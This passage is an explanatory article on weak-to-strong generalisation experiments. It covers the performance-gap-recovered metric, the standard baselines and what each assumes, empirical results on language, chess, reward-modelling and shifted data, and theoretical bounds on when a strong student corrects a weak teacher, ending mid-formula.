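# Baseline methods in weak-to-strong generalisation experiments and what each assumes

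## What is a weak-to-strong experiment, and which baselines does it use?

In a weak-to-strong experiment, researchers train a capable language model on answers from a less capable model, then measure how far the capable model outperforms the less capable one. This is a small-scale substitute for a problem that researchers expect with future AI systems, when people will have to train and check models whose work they cannot fully evaluate. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the setup in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). It is still the usual starting point, including for theoretical work such as *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), where both models are simple linear regressions.

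### The problem behind the experiments

Developers steer today's language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more frequent. This works as long as the raters can tell good output from bad. Burns and colleagues imagine a future assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Human reviewers could not reliably tell whether the code does what users asked, whether the assistant's answers about it are honest, or whether it is safe to run. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives much the same example and adds that models already generate vast amounts of code.

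Nobody can run the experiment on a model that far ahead of people, so Burns and colleagues move the whole arrangement down a level. A small model takes the place of the human supervisor, and a larger model takes the place of the superhuman one. The tasks are ones for which researchers already have correct answers, which means they can measure exactly how much the poor supervision cost. (The stand-in is imperfect, since a future model may imitate human errors more easily than today's large models imitate the errors of small ones.)

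Researchers hope that the larger model will draw on what it learned before the experiment, rather than just learn to reproduce the errors in its training labels. Burns and colleagues argue that a model that can write complicated code should also have some internal representation of whether that code follows the user's instructions. If so, the weak supervisor's labels don't have to teach the model the task. They only have to indicate which of its existing abilities the researchers want, and fairly noisy labels might be enough for that.

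### Base models, finetuning and the three steps

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about the world, but it continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. Given a question, it may well produce more questions. Finetuning is a further, much shorter round of training on examples of one particular task. Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

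Suppose the task is to mark proposed answers to science questions as true or false, and researchers have a dataset with the correct label for every answer. The experiment then has three steps.

1. **Make the weak teacher.** Researchers split the dataset in half and finetune a small model on the first half, with the correct labels.
2. **Train the strong student.** The small model predicts a label for every example in the second half. Researchers set aside the correct labels for that half and finetune a large model on these predictions, the weak labels.
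3. **Find the ceiling.** Researchers take a fresh copy of the same large model and finetune it on correct labels. Its score stands for what the student could have reached with perfect supervision.

The first step splits the data so that the teacher doesn't label examples it was trained on. A model tends to do very well on such examples, so the weak labels would be far too accurate and the experiment would no longer test weak supervision. For the same reason, Burns and colleagues put related examples, such as several answers to one question, into the same half.

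Researchers evaluate the teacher, student and ceiling model on the same test, scoring their answers against correct labels. In the situation the experiment simulates, nobody would have the correct labels or be able to train the ceiling model.

The original study ran these steps on three kinds of task. The first was a group of 22 standard language datasets, covering subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment. The researchers converted them all to yes-or-no form, so a multiple-choice question became a set of question-and-answer pairs, each true or false. They also balanced the classes, so random guessing scores 50%. The second was chess puzzles, in which the model has to write out the best first move. The teacher and student each trained on a different set of 50,000 puzzles, and the test had 5,000. The third was reward modelling, where a model predicts which of two chatbot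 replies a person preferred. This task is closest to the real worry, because RLHF uses such a model to decide which behaviour to reinforce.

### Performance gap recovered

The three scores combine into one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

Say the weak teacher gets 60% of the test right, the strong student gets 70%, and the ceiling is 80%. The gap between teacher and ceiling is 20 points, and the student gains 10 of them, so PGR is 10/20, or 0.5.

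A student that scores 60%, no better than its teacher, has a PGR of 0, and one that scores 80% has a PGR of 1. PGR can also fall outside that range. A student that scored 55% after training would have a PGR of −0.25. A PGR above 1 is possible because the ceiling is only the score from one particular way of training on correct labels. Burns and colleagues describe the ceiling, intuitively, as everything the strong model knows, but a single finetuning run may not draw all of that out.

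The ceiling model therefore needs the same treatment as the student. In one set of reward-modelling experiments, Burns and colleagues gave the student an extra round of training on the text of the chatbot conversations, without any preference labels. They did the same for the ceiling model before computing PGR. Otherwise, the improvement from the additional text would have raised PGR and been wrongly attributed to weak supervision.

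PGR measures the student's improvement from the teacher's score. Some papers, such as *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), measure it from the untrained student's score instead, which generally gives a different fraction for the same student.

### Soft labels and calibration

On yes-or-no tasks, Burns and colleagues used soft labels, which give the probability that the teacher assigned to each answer, instead of a plain "true" or "false". A soft label of 0.7 for "true" preserves some of the teacher's doubt, which a hard label of "true" would discard.

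The difference shows up in the training objective. The usual objective for such tasks is cross-entropy. If the label gives "true" a probability of $q$ and the student gives it $p$, the penalty is

$$-q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

and it is smallest when $p = q$. With a soft label of 0.7, then, training pulls the student towards 0.7. A hard "true" sets $q = 1$ and pulls the student towards complete certainty, even if the teacher was barely leaning that way. The chess experiments did use hard labels: the student saw only the move that the teacher rated most likely.

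With soft labels, it matters whether the teacher is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated teacher gives 1,000 labels at 80% confidence, about 800 are right. An overconfident teacher might get only 650 right. Calibration is separate from accuracy. On a balanced dataset, a teacher that answered 0.5 to everything would be perfectly calibrated, but its labels would carry no information about the right answers.

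### What a baseline is for

A baseline is a simple, established method that researchers compare with a new one. A new method's PGR of 0.6 may be impressive or trivial, depending on what direct training on the same weak labels would have reached.

Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues (2025) write in *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* that a baseline has to help answer the research question and should get the same treatment as the method under study, above all the same tuning. Every training run depends on settings that researchers choose beforehand, such as the learning rate (how far the model's parameters move at each step), and a poor choice can ruin a good method. Researchers naturally spend weeks on the settings for their own method and may be tempted to copy the baseline's settings from elsewhere.

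Weak baselines explain much of the claimed progress in research on optimizers, the rules that turn a model's errors into changes to its parameters. AdamW has been the standard optimizer for language models for years. Many papers proposed replacements, and several claimed to double the speed of training. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten alternatives with AdamW, tuning all of them carefully. Changing only the learning rate in an AdamW recipe that many earlier papers had used made training of a small model up to twice as fast. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a properly tuned AdamW, and the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times for the largest models in the study.

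Weak-to-strong research is open to the same mistake. Burns and colleagues write that they did not optimally tune the methods in their appendix of mostly discouraging results, and that some might do well with more effort. One of those methods, confidence filtering, is now a standard baseline. For a later comparison at Anthropic, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had two people spend seven days tuning four of the baselines below (all the trained ones except the confidence loss).

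Tuning needs a score, and the natural one is accuracy on correct labels, which the imagined human supervisor lacks. Optimizer research does not have this problem. On the language datasets, Burns and colleagues decided when to stop training by checking agreement with weak labels on held-out examples, which a real supervisor could also do. However, they looked at correct labels many times while developing their methods. As a partial safeguard, they kept their largest model and many of the datasets out of that process.

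A fair comparison also requires treating methods equally in the data they train on. A method that selects the best weak labels changes both the quality and the number of training examples, and either change could affect the result. In the experiments of Uzunoğlu and colleagues, the methods differ only in how they choose examples, and the naive baseline trains on a random selection. In other papers, the naive baseline usually trains on all the weak labels.

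### The standard baselines

The simplest baseline, **zero-shot prompting**, involves no training. Researchers give the strong base model the question with an instruction but no worked examples, and compare the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next word. If a student trained on weak labels cannot beat this baseline, the labels have added nothing.

**Direct training** finetunes the student on all the weak labels as they are. Papers call it naive or vanilla finetuning, and the three steps above describe it.

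**Confidence filtering** finetunes the student only on the examples where the weak teacher is most confident. Burns and colleagues tried keeping the top 5% to 20% of each class.

The **confidence loss** keeps the weak labels but adds a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they disagree with the weak label. Burns and colleagues designed it to stop the student from copying the teacher's mistakes.

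**Unsupervised elicitation** uses no weak teacher and takes the training labels from the strong model's own predictions. The simplest form uses the model's zero-shot answers. A more elaborate method, described in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), searches for labels that do not contradict each other, where the model can predict each label from the others. All such methods need the target concept to be salient, meaning that it stands out more than competing concepts in the model's internal representations. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual test datasets make this easy because they often contain nothing more salient than truth, have equal numbers of true and false examples, and include only questions that the model can answer.

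**Critic training** tries to improve the weak teacher's judgements. Researchers use reinforcement learning to train the strong student to write critiques of an answer. The teacher reads these critiques before judging the answer. The idea comes from work on helping human raters. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), critiques written by models have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics also invent problems.

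Each method therefore relies on an assumption that its users could not check outside the laboratory, where there are no correct labels.

| Baseline | Where the training signal comes from | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | Nowhere; the student gets only a prompt | A good prompt is enough to bring out the ability |
| Direct training | All the weak labels | The student learns the intended task more readily than the teacher's errors |
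| Confidence filtering | The weak labels with the highest teacher confidence | Confident labels are more often correct, and the examples that remain still represent the task |
| Confidence loss | The weak labels, mixed with the student's own predictions | When the student confidently disagrees with the teacher, the student is usually right |
| Unsupervised elicitation | The strong model's own predictions | The intended concept is already the salient one in the model |
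| Critic training | The weak teacher's judgements, made with the student's critiques in view | Critiques improve the teacher's judgement, and false ones seldom mislead it |

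## What happens when a strong model is trained directly on weak labels?

Direct training treats the teacher's predictions as correct labels. The student is still usually more accurate than the teacher. The gain depends heavily on the task, and in the original study it was smallest on reward modelling, the task closest to RLHF.

### How direct training works

A language model normally ends in a layer that scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word). For the language datasets, Burns and colleagues replaced that layer with one that has two outputs, "true" and "false". They then finetuned the model with the cross-entropy penalty to bring its probabilities close to the teacher's soft labels. They trained for at most two epochs (passes through the data) and based early stopping only on weak labels.

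The chess and reward-modelling runs had no early stopping of any kind. On chess, the student made five passes over the teacher's preferred moves. In reward modelling it made only one pass. A reward model gives each chatbot reply a score $s$, and the difference between two scores becomes a probability:

$$P(\text{reply 2 preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_2 - s_1)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 for the second reply gives about 0.88. The soft label was the teacher's probability, calculated in the same way.

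This procedure doesn't identify which labels are wrong, so the training loss is lowest for a student that reproduces all of the teacher's predictions, including its mistakes. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the language experiments on open models, points out that such a student would have a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues expect this result if the training data were unlimited. Direct training therefore helps only to the extent that the student disagrees with the teacher's labels, specifically where those labels are wrong.

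The method therefore assumes that the student will learn the task more readily than it learns the errors. Imagine a teacher that labels science answers fairly well but tends to mark long ones as true. The rule "true answers, plus most of the long ones" fits its labels better than the rule "true answers" does. But a student that learned to tell true from false during pretraining may settle on the simpler rule after a few hundred examples, and it would need many more to learn the exception. EleutherAI describes this in Bayesian terms: the data favour the teacher's heuristics, while the student starts with a stronger prior belief in the truth. (Theorists have derived conditions under which this works in simplified models.)

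### Results from the original study

Burns and colleagues trained students of many sizes on labels from teachers of many sizes, and the student beat its teacher in almost every pairing. The pattern in how much of the performance gap the students recovered was different for each kind of task.

On the 22 language datasets, median PGR was above 0.2 even when a very weak teacher supervised a student with many orders of magnitude more pretraining compute. It rose with teacher size and with student size, and was often above 0.5 for the largest students. In the paper's headline result, GPT-4 typically recovers about half the gap when its teacher is roughly as capable as GPT-2. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, median PGR was only about 0.25.

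In chess, the trend was reversed, and larger students recovered less of the gap for a given teacher. PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers and could exceed 0.4 when the teacher was not much smaller than the student. Some students with very weak teachers did worse than the same model without finetuning. The pretraining data contained games by fairly strong players, so these models could already find many good moves, and training on the weak labels made them worse at finding them.

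Reward modelling gave the poorest results. PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never passed 0.2, even when teacher and student were fairly close in size. The extra round of training on conversation text raised PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models unless researchers find something better.

Since small steps in model size worked better than large ones on chess, they also tried *bootstrapping*, which repeats direct training through a chain of models. The first teacher labels data for a slightly larger model, that model labels data for a larger one, and so on. With two intermediate models, PGR on chess improved, especially for the largest students. The gains on language tasks were small, and reward modelling did not improve. Uzunoğlu and colleagues later built a similar chain for chess with the open Qwen3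 models, but it added very little. Its largest student solved 39.1% of the puzzles, against 38.1% for one trained directly on the smallest model's labels.

### How much the student copies

Burns and colleagues measured how far students imitate their teachers by calculating agreement, the share of test examples on which the two give the same answer. Agreement was consistently high on all three kinds of task, and often clearly higher than the teacher's accuracy, which is possible only if the student repeats some of the teacher's errors. If the teacher is right 70% of the time and the two agree 80% of the time, for example, the teacher's correct answers account for at most 70 points of agreement. At least 10 points must come from its mistakes, so the student repeats at least a third of them.

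A student can copy a lot and still come out ahead. On a yes-or-no task, let $w$ be the teacher's accuracy, $a$ the student's rate of agreement where the teacher is right, and $b$ its rate of agreement where the teacher is wrong. Then

$$\text{student accuracy} = w\,a + (1-w)(1-b)$$

Suppose the weak teacher labels 70% of examples correctly ($w = 0.7$), and the student agrees with it on 95% of those ($a = 0.95$) and on 60% of the examples the teacher gets wrong ($b = 0.6$). The student is then right 78.5% of the time, 8.5 points more than the teacher, even though it copies most of the teacher's errors. This is because it corrects the teacher on 12% of all examples and introduces new errors on only 3.5%.

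Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their teachers' errors than smaller students did, even though larger students have more capacity to fit whatever labels they get. The trend was strongest on examples the teacher got wrong. They suggest that a pretrained model has difficulty fitting the errors of a smaller one, at least with the limited data of a finetuning run. If that's right, the assumption behind direct training holds better as the student grows, provided that the teacher's errors stay hard to imitate.

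*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports similar evidence from open models. It covers 12 pairs, with teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 of the same language tasks. The student was correct on 71.9% of the test examples that the teacher got wrong and the ceiling model got right, so it rejected most of the errors it was capable of rejecting. However, the training objective also rewarded the student's confidence, and a student trained directly on the weak labels without that reward may well copy more of the teacher's errors.

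The researchers also looked at the reverse case, where the teacher was right and the ceiling model was wrong. The student was correct 42.2% of the time in these cases, which they attribute to knowledge passed on from the teacher. Some of this could be variation between two finetuning runs of the same model. Still, students gained more on tasks where their errors overlapped less with the teacher's, and this correlation remained, though much weaker, after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy.

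### Accuracy can peak before training ends

A student trained directly on weak labels can overfit to the teacher's systematic errors, and this can begin during the first pass through the data. Ordinary overfitting, by contrast, means memorising individual training examples, typically after seeing them several times. On reward modelling, Burns and colleagues tracked accuracy on correct labels throughout the single epoch of training. Accuracy usually kept rising when teacher and student were close in size, but when they were far apart, it often rose at first and then started to fall well before the epoch ended.

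To estimate how much performance is lost by training too long, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to find the best point in each run. Stopping there would have added about 0.05 to PGR on reward modelling. On the language tasks, it would have added about 0.15 compared with the end of training, and about 0.10 compared with stopping on the basis of weak labels. A real supervisor could not do this, and Burns and colleagues call it cheating. The gains are also probably slightly overestimated, because each best point was chosen from many noisy measurements. Still, the results show that further training on the weak labels undoes part of the student's earlier improvement.

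In preliminary experiments, Burns and colleagues tried the usual remedies for overfitting, including stronger penalties on large parameter values, randomly switching off parts of the network, and restricting how much finetuning could change each layer. They also tried a loss function designed for noisy labels and added random noise to the weak labels. None of these produced a significant improvement, but the confidence loss did reduce overfitting on language tasks.

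Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, also found significant overfitting to wrong labels when they trained three families of language models on mathematics. However, fitting errors in the training data doesn't always hurt performance on new examples. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyses *benign overfitting*, where the student reproduces the teacher's mistakes on its training examples but still generalises better on the test set.

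The student's answers also seem to understate what it has learned. Burns and colleagues tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input while the model stays fixed. On a subset of the language tasks, a probe trained with correct labels reached 72% accuracy on the original base model. After direct training on weak labels, the same kind of probe reached 78%, well above the accuracy of the student's own answers, while full finetuning on correct labels reached 82%. Training on weak labels had apparently made the right answers easier to extract from the model's activations, even though its output still followed some of the teacher's errors. Because the probe needs correct labels, it can help diagnose what the student has learned but can't replace direct training.

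### Experiments with artificial errors

If the student's performance depends entirely on whether it can learn the teacher's errors, then two sets of labels with the same accuracy but different errors should give different results. Burns and colleagues tested this by constructing labels with deliberate errors.

The first experiments used linear probes on SciQ, a set of science questions. A mid-sized model turned each question into a long list of numbers, its internal features. The teacher was a probe that used only the first few features, and the student was a probe that used all of them. The student could therefore copy the teacher exactly by ignoring the extra features. It did barely better than the teacher, and it matched the teacher's answers more often than those answers were correct.

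They then replaced the teacher's labels with correct labels, flipping some at random until the accuracy was the same. This time the student was far more accurate than its labels. This happens because, if each label is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the question, the cross-entropy penalty is lowest when the student gives the correct answer a probability of $1-e$. As long as $e$ is below 0.5, the correct answer still has the higher probability, so with enough data the student's yes-or-no answers will be correct.

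Burns and colleagues tested a mixture of random and systematic errors by randomly flipping some of the labels from a 300-feature teacher. The student trained on these labels was about as accurate as the teacher had been before the flips. As expected, it had averaged away the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

With full finetuning on three language datasets, they again held the error rate constant and varied which labels were wrong. They flipped labels either at random or on one type of question: the longest, the shortest, those the ceiling model was least sure of, or those it got right with the most confidence. PGR varied widely across these versions. Students learned errors tied to question length much faster than they learned a real teacher's errors. With random errors, accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

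In the last experiment, the researchers made copying trivial by giving every question an extra sentence that stated the teacher's answer and asked the student for its opinion. The student could then reach a very low penalty by repeating a word from the prompt, and average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

That result is a reason not to read too much into the good numbers on language tasks. If a future model can predict its human supervisors almost as easily as this student could read the teacher's answer, the supervisors may get a result closer to 0.002. Nobody knows how large this effect will be in practice.

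### Later results on open models

Researchers outside OpenAI have reproduced the basic effect. EleutherAI used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters (Qwen1.5) and a student with 8 billion (Llama 3) on 25 datasets. On four, every model was nearly perfect, and PGR was positive on the other 21. The default objective in these runs included the confidence term, but EleutherAI also tried plain cross-entropy and found no alternative convincingly better. This result suggests that direct training may already bring out nearly everything a model of this size knows about such tasks. In *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, Ye, Xiao and Hui (2025) report that students also outperform their teachers on those three subjects, which are closer to what developers would want a supervised model to judge.

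The size of the effect is much less stable. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) ran direct training on a Qwen-14B student, using OpenAI's published code and its default settings. They compared two teachers on three of the original datasets.

| Teacher | Dataset | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ (science) | 64.7% | 77.9% | 93.4% | 0.46 |
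| GPT-2 | BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 64.9% | 65.9% | 89.9% | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA (commonsense reading) | 67.2% | 72.0% | 89.7% | 0.21 |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 83.8% | 88.1% | 93.4% | 0.45 |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 78.9% | 80.9% | 89.9% | 0.18 |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 79.1% | 81.4% | 89.7% | 0.21 |

Teacher accuracy alone does not predict how well direct training will work. The GPT-2 teacher was about equally accurate on SciQ and BoolQ, and the ceilings were fairly close, but the student gained 13 points on one dataset and 1 point on the other.

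Preference data remains difficult. Wen and colleagues tuned four methods, including direct training, on a chat preference dataset, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. That is better than the 0.1 that OpenAI typically got, although the models and data were different.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained newer models on randomly chosen weak labels and measured recovery, the gain over the untrained student as a fraction of the gain from correct labels. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, OLMo2 with 13 billion parameters improved from 73.8% to 74.7%, compared with 81.2% with correct labels, for a recovery of 0.12. Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters improved from 79.4% to 86.0%, compared with 87.0% with correct labels, for a recovery of 0.87. In both cases the teacher was the smallest model of the same family and was far less accurate than the untrained student.

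Their chess results are stranger. The smallest Qwen3 model found the right move in only 6.9% of puzzles, but a 14-billion-parameter student trained on its moves found it in 38.1%, close to the 39.9% it reached with correct labels. The OLMo2 teacher was right in 28.5% of puzzles, and its largest student reached only 38.3%, far below the 54.5% it reached with correct labels. Untrained models scored zero in this evaluation, so part of every gain probably comes from learning to answer in the expected form. It may also help that wrong moves are spread over many possibilities, which would make them more like the random errors in the SciQ experiment.

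### When the data are unfamiliar to the teacher

In the experiments so far, the teacher usually learned the task on examples much like the ones it later labelled. Human supervisors may not have this advantage. For example, a radiologist who is used to one type of scanner may misread images from another. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, simulated this mismatch by training the teacher on one kind of data and having it label another.

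Jeon and colleagues first used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to teach a much better network that had learned from unlabelled images. On ordinary photographs, they got a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.74, compared with the 0.58 Burns and colleagues had found with the same pairing. They then had AlexNet label distorted photographs, covering 19 kinds of distortion such as blur, frost and digital noise, and trained and tested the student on these images. The student ended up less accurate than its teacher on 11 of the 19 kinds.

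That count averages two versions of the experiment. PGR was negative for six distortions when the teacher was the standard AlexNet, and for most distortions when the teachers were AlexNets whose final layer the researchers had retrained. The shortfalls were also small, and the worst average PGR for any distortion was about −0.08. On images with heavy digital noise, the retrained AlexNets were right about 4.7% of the time, the student 3.9% and the ceiling model 40%. In such a case, it hardly matters whether the student scores slightly above or below its teacher, because direct training brought out none of the ability that would have let it reach 40%.

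Natural changes in the data were about as damaging. Jeon and colleagues used wildlife photographs from new camera locations, tissue scans from a different hospital, and satellite images from a different period. PGR averaged 0.02 across the three, compared with about 0.6 for the same pair of models on ordinary photographs. On the satellite images, the student again scored below its teacher, at 25.7% against 26.2%, and the ceiling was 59.7%.

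Language models performed better under the shift. On Amazon reviews from authors not in the teacher's training data, PGR was 0.11 for a pair of Llama models and 0.30 for a pair of Qwen models, compared with 0.31 and 0.53 without the shift. In a preference test, PGR was 0.22 when a teacher trained to recognise helpful replies labelled pairs of replies for harmlessness, and 0.23 when the teacher was trained on harmlessness. The shifted runs had more training data in both comparisons, three times as much in the preference test, so the shift probably lowers PGR by more than these differences.

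Jeon and colleagues' own method trains the student on labels from several teachers and learns during training how much weight to give each teacher. With three teachers, it raised average PGR on the natural image shifts from 0.02 to 0.16.

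## What must be true of the weak labels for direct training to work?

Since a student that fits the weak labels perfectly has a PGR of 0, direct training works only if something keeps the student from reproducing the teacher's errors. Most of the theory is about what could prevent this. The student's features may be unable to express the errors, or the student may be unable to fit a wrong label without making its answers worse on similar examples with correct labels. More pessimistic researchers conclude that often nothing prevents the student from reproducing the errors, and that it is better to repair the labels before training on them.

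### Random errors and concentrated errors

Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 science answers as true or false and gets 800 right. The answers include 750 short ones and 250 long ones, and half of each kind are true. The teacher makes as many errors on true answers as on false ones. The student can already tell true answers from false ones. For each group of answers it treats separately, it learns to give the label the teacher gave most often in that group.

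| Where the 200 wrong labels are | Wrong labels, short answers | Wrong labels, long answers | Student that uses length | Student that ignores length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread at random | 150 of 750 | 50 of 250 | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| All on long answers | 0 of 750 | 200 of 250 | 75% correct | 100% correct |

When errors are random, 80% of the labels in every group are right, so the student always learns the right answer. When all the errors are on long answers, a student that uses length learns to call true long answers false and false ones true. It gets all 250 long answers wrong, which makes it less accurate than its teacher, which labelled 50 of them correctly. For a student that ignores length, 80% of the labels on true answers are still "true", so it corrects every error.

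The failure occurs when wrong labels outnumber right ones in a group that the student treats separately. Concentrating the errors in one group is not enough to cause it. If the same 200 errors were spread over 500 long answers, only 40% of those labels would be wrong, and both students would correct them. This fits the results Burns and colleagues got with random errors and with errors tied to question length.

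Real teachers are unlikely to make purely random errors. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point out that a teacher model is a fixed function of its input. It therefore mislabels the same inputs every time, so much of the older theory of learning from noisy labels does not apply.

### The misfit inequality

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that a student can be guaranteed to beat its teacher, and by how much. They study regression, where a model predicts a number. Each model has a fixed representation, meaning the list of features it computes from an input, and finetuning only fits a final layer on top. Let $d(f,g)$ be the mean squared difference between two sets of predictions over the whole distribution of inputs. Then

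$$d(\text{student}, \text{truth}) \le d(\text{teacher}, \text{truth}) - d(\text{student}, \text{teacher})$$

The last term is the *misfit*, the student's remaining error on the weak labels. If the teacher's error is 0.40 and the misfit is 0.15, the student's error is at most 0.25. If the student copies the teacher perfectly, the misfit is zero and the inequality guarantees no improvement over the teacher.

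The inequality requires three conditions. The true function must be among those the student can learn. That set of functions must also be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. A linear final layer satisfies this condition. Training must also find the function in the set that is closest to the teacher's.

The proof is short. Expanding the square gives

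$$d(\text{teacher},\text{truth}) = d(\text{student},\text{truth}) + d(\text{student},\text{teacher}) + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{truth}-\text{student})(\text{student}-\text{teacher})\big]$$

The last term can't be negative, because the student is already the closest point in the set to the teacher. If the term were negative, moving the student slightly towards the truth would bring it closer to the teacher, and it would stay inside the set because the set is convex. Since the term is zero or positive, dropping it leaves the inequality. This is Pythagoras's theorem for a triangle whose angle at the student is at least 90 degrees.

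For a linear layer with no restrictions on its weights, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the gain equals the misfit. The student then copies the part of the teacher's error that its features can express and drops the rest. So although the inequality makes no explicit assumption about the weak labels, it still requires a good share of their error to lie outside what the student can represent.

In practice the student sees a limited number of examples, $n$, and can only approximate the truth, with an error of at least $\varepsilon$. Charikar and colleagues show that the inequality still holds with extra terms that shrink like $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $n^{-1/4}$. Halving the second term takes 16 times as many examples. Still, gain and misfit matched closely in their experiments with artificial data, predicted properties of molecules, and scores for essays and reviews.

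Most weak-to-strong experiments involve classification, which this theorem does not cover. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, prove a version for cross-entropy (XE):

$$\text{XE}(\text{truth}\,\|\,\text{student}) \le \text{XE}(\text{truth}\,\|\,\text{teacher}) - \text{KL}(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{teacher})$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and depends on their order. The proof requires the student to minimise KL(student‖teacher), whereas ordinary cross-entropy training minimises KL(teacher‖student), so the result does not strictly apply to direct training as Burns and colleagues ran it. The usual classifiers also fail the convexity condition. Mulgund and Pabbaraju address this by averaging many output layers on top of the same student,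 and in their experiments about 100 were enough for the gain to follow the misfit. Even then, lower cross-entropy does not guarantee higher accuracy, which is what PGR is computed from on the language tasks.

### Wrong labels with correctly labelled neighbours

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan argue that the structure of the data can keep a student from copying its teacher's errors. Suppose the teacher mislabels a film review but correctly labels many close paraphrases of it. A student that answers the paraphrases correctly and gives similar texts the same answer will also answer the mislabelled review correctly. To reproduce the wrong label, it would have to get the paraphrases wrong too, which would raise its training loss.

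They call this effect *pseudolabel correction*, or label correction for short. The theorem treats each true class separately and assumes that the teacher mislabels a share $\alpha$ of it, less than half. It also needs a number $c$ for *expansion*, which describes how well correct labels reach the wrong ones. Consider any sufficiently large set of correctly labelled examples that the student might answer correctly and consistently. If the set makes up a share $p$ of all the correctly labelled examples, its neighbours must include more than a share $c \cdot p$ of the mislabelled ones. Provided that the student fits the weak labels reasonably well,

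$$\text{student error} \le e + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right) + \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,r$$

where $e$ is how often the student disagrees with the weak labels and $r$ is the share of examples where it answers some neighbour differently. Suppose that 20% of the labels are wrong, the student disagrees with 20% of them, expansion is 0.9 and the student is perfectly consistent. Its error is then at most $0.2 + 0.2(1 - 1.35) = 0.13$, better than the teacher's 0.20. Without any assumption about neighbours, the best available bound would be 0.40.

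In the worked example above, the concentrated errors break this condition if paraphrases of a long answer are also long. The mislabelled answers then have few correctly labelled neighbours, so the student has little to learn the correct labels from.

A second theorem covers *coverage expansion*, where the student does well on a region that the teacher left unlabelled. This matters for any method that throws away some of the weak labels, as confidence filtering does. It assumes that unlabelled examples have neighbours among both the correct and the incorrect labels. For a perfectly consistent student, the error on the unlabelled region is at most

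$$\frac{e - c\alpha}{c(1-2\alpha)}$$

or a small threshold $q$, whichever is larger. With the same numbers as before, the fraction comes to about 0.04. Both theorems also hold in a modified form for students that give most examples the same answer as most of their neighbours, which is a much more realistic demand than perfect consistency.

To test the theory, Lang and colleagues used a crude teacher for film reviews. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a model that turns text into features. Language models generated the paraphrases used as neighbours.

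| True class | Measured expansion | Wrong weak labels | Bound on student error | Student error (worst of 5 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected the labels for negative reviews and slightly worsened those for positive ones, as the bounds had suggested. On reviews without a label, its error was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, well below the 50% expected from guessing. This is one small experiment on an easy task, and the heuristic used to estimate expansion can miss the worst case. But it does show that a student can correct its teacher's labels on one class and not on the other.

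The student's features matter as much as the labels. Lang and colleagues note that a classifier based on word counts could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". It would match every weak label and learn nothing about reviews that contain neither word.

### What the teacher's representation leaves out

The misfit inequality tells us how much the student gains, but not what keeps it below its ceiling. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman address this in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They also treat finetuning as fitting a linear layer to fixed features, and they separate each model's main features, which a finite sample reflects reliably, from a remainder that behaves much like noise. Their main result is

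$$\text{gap} \approx \left\| P_s\,(I - P_w)\,\frac{y}{\sqrt{n}} \right\|^2$$

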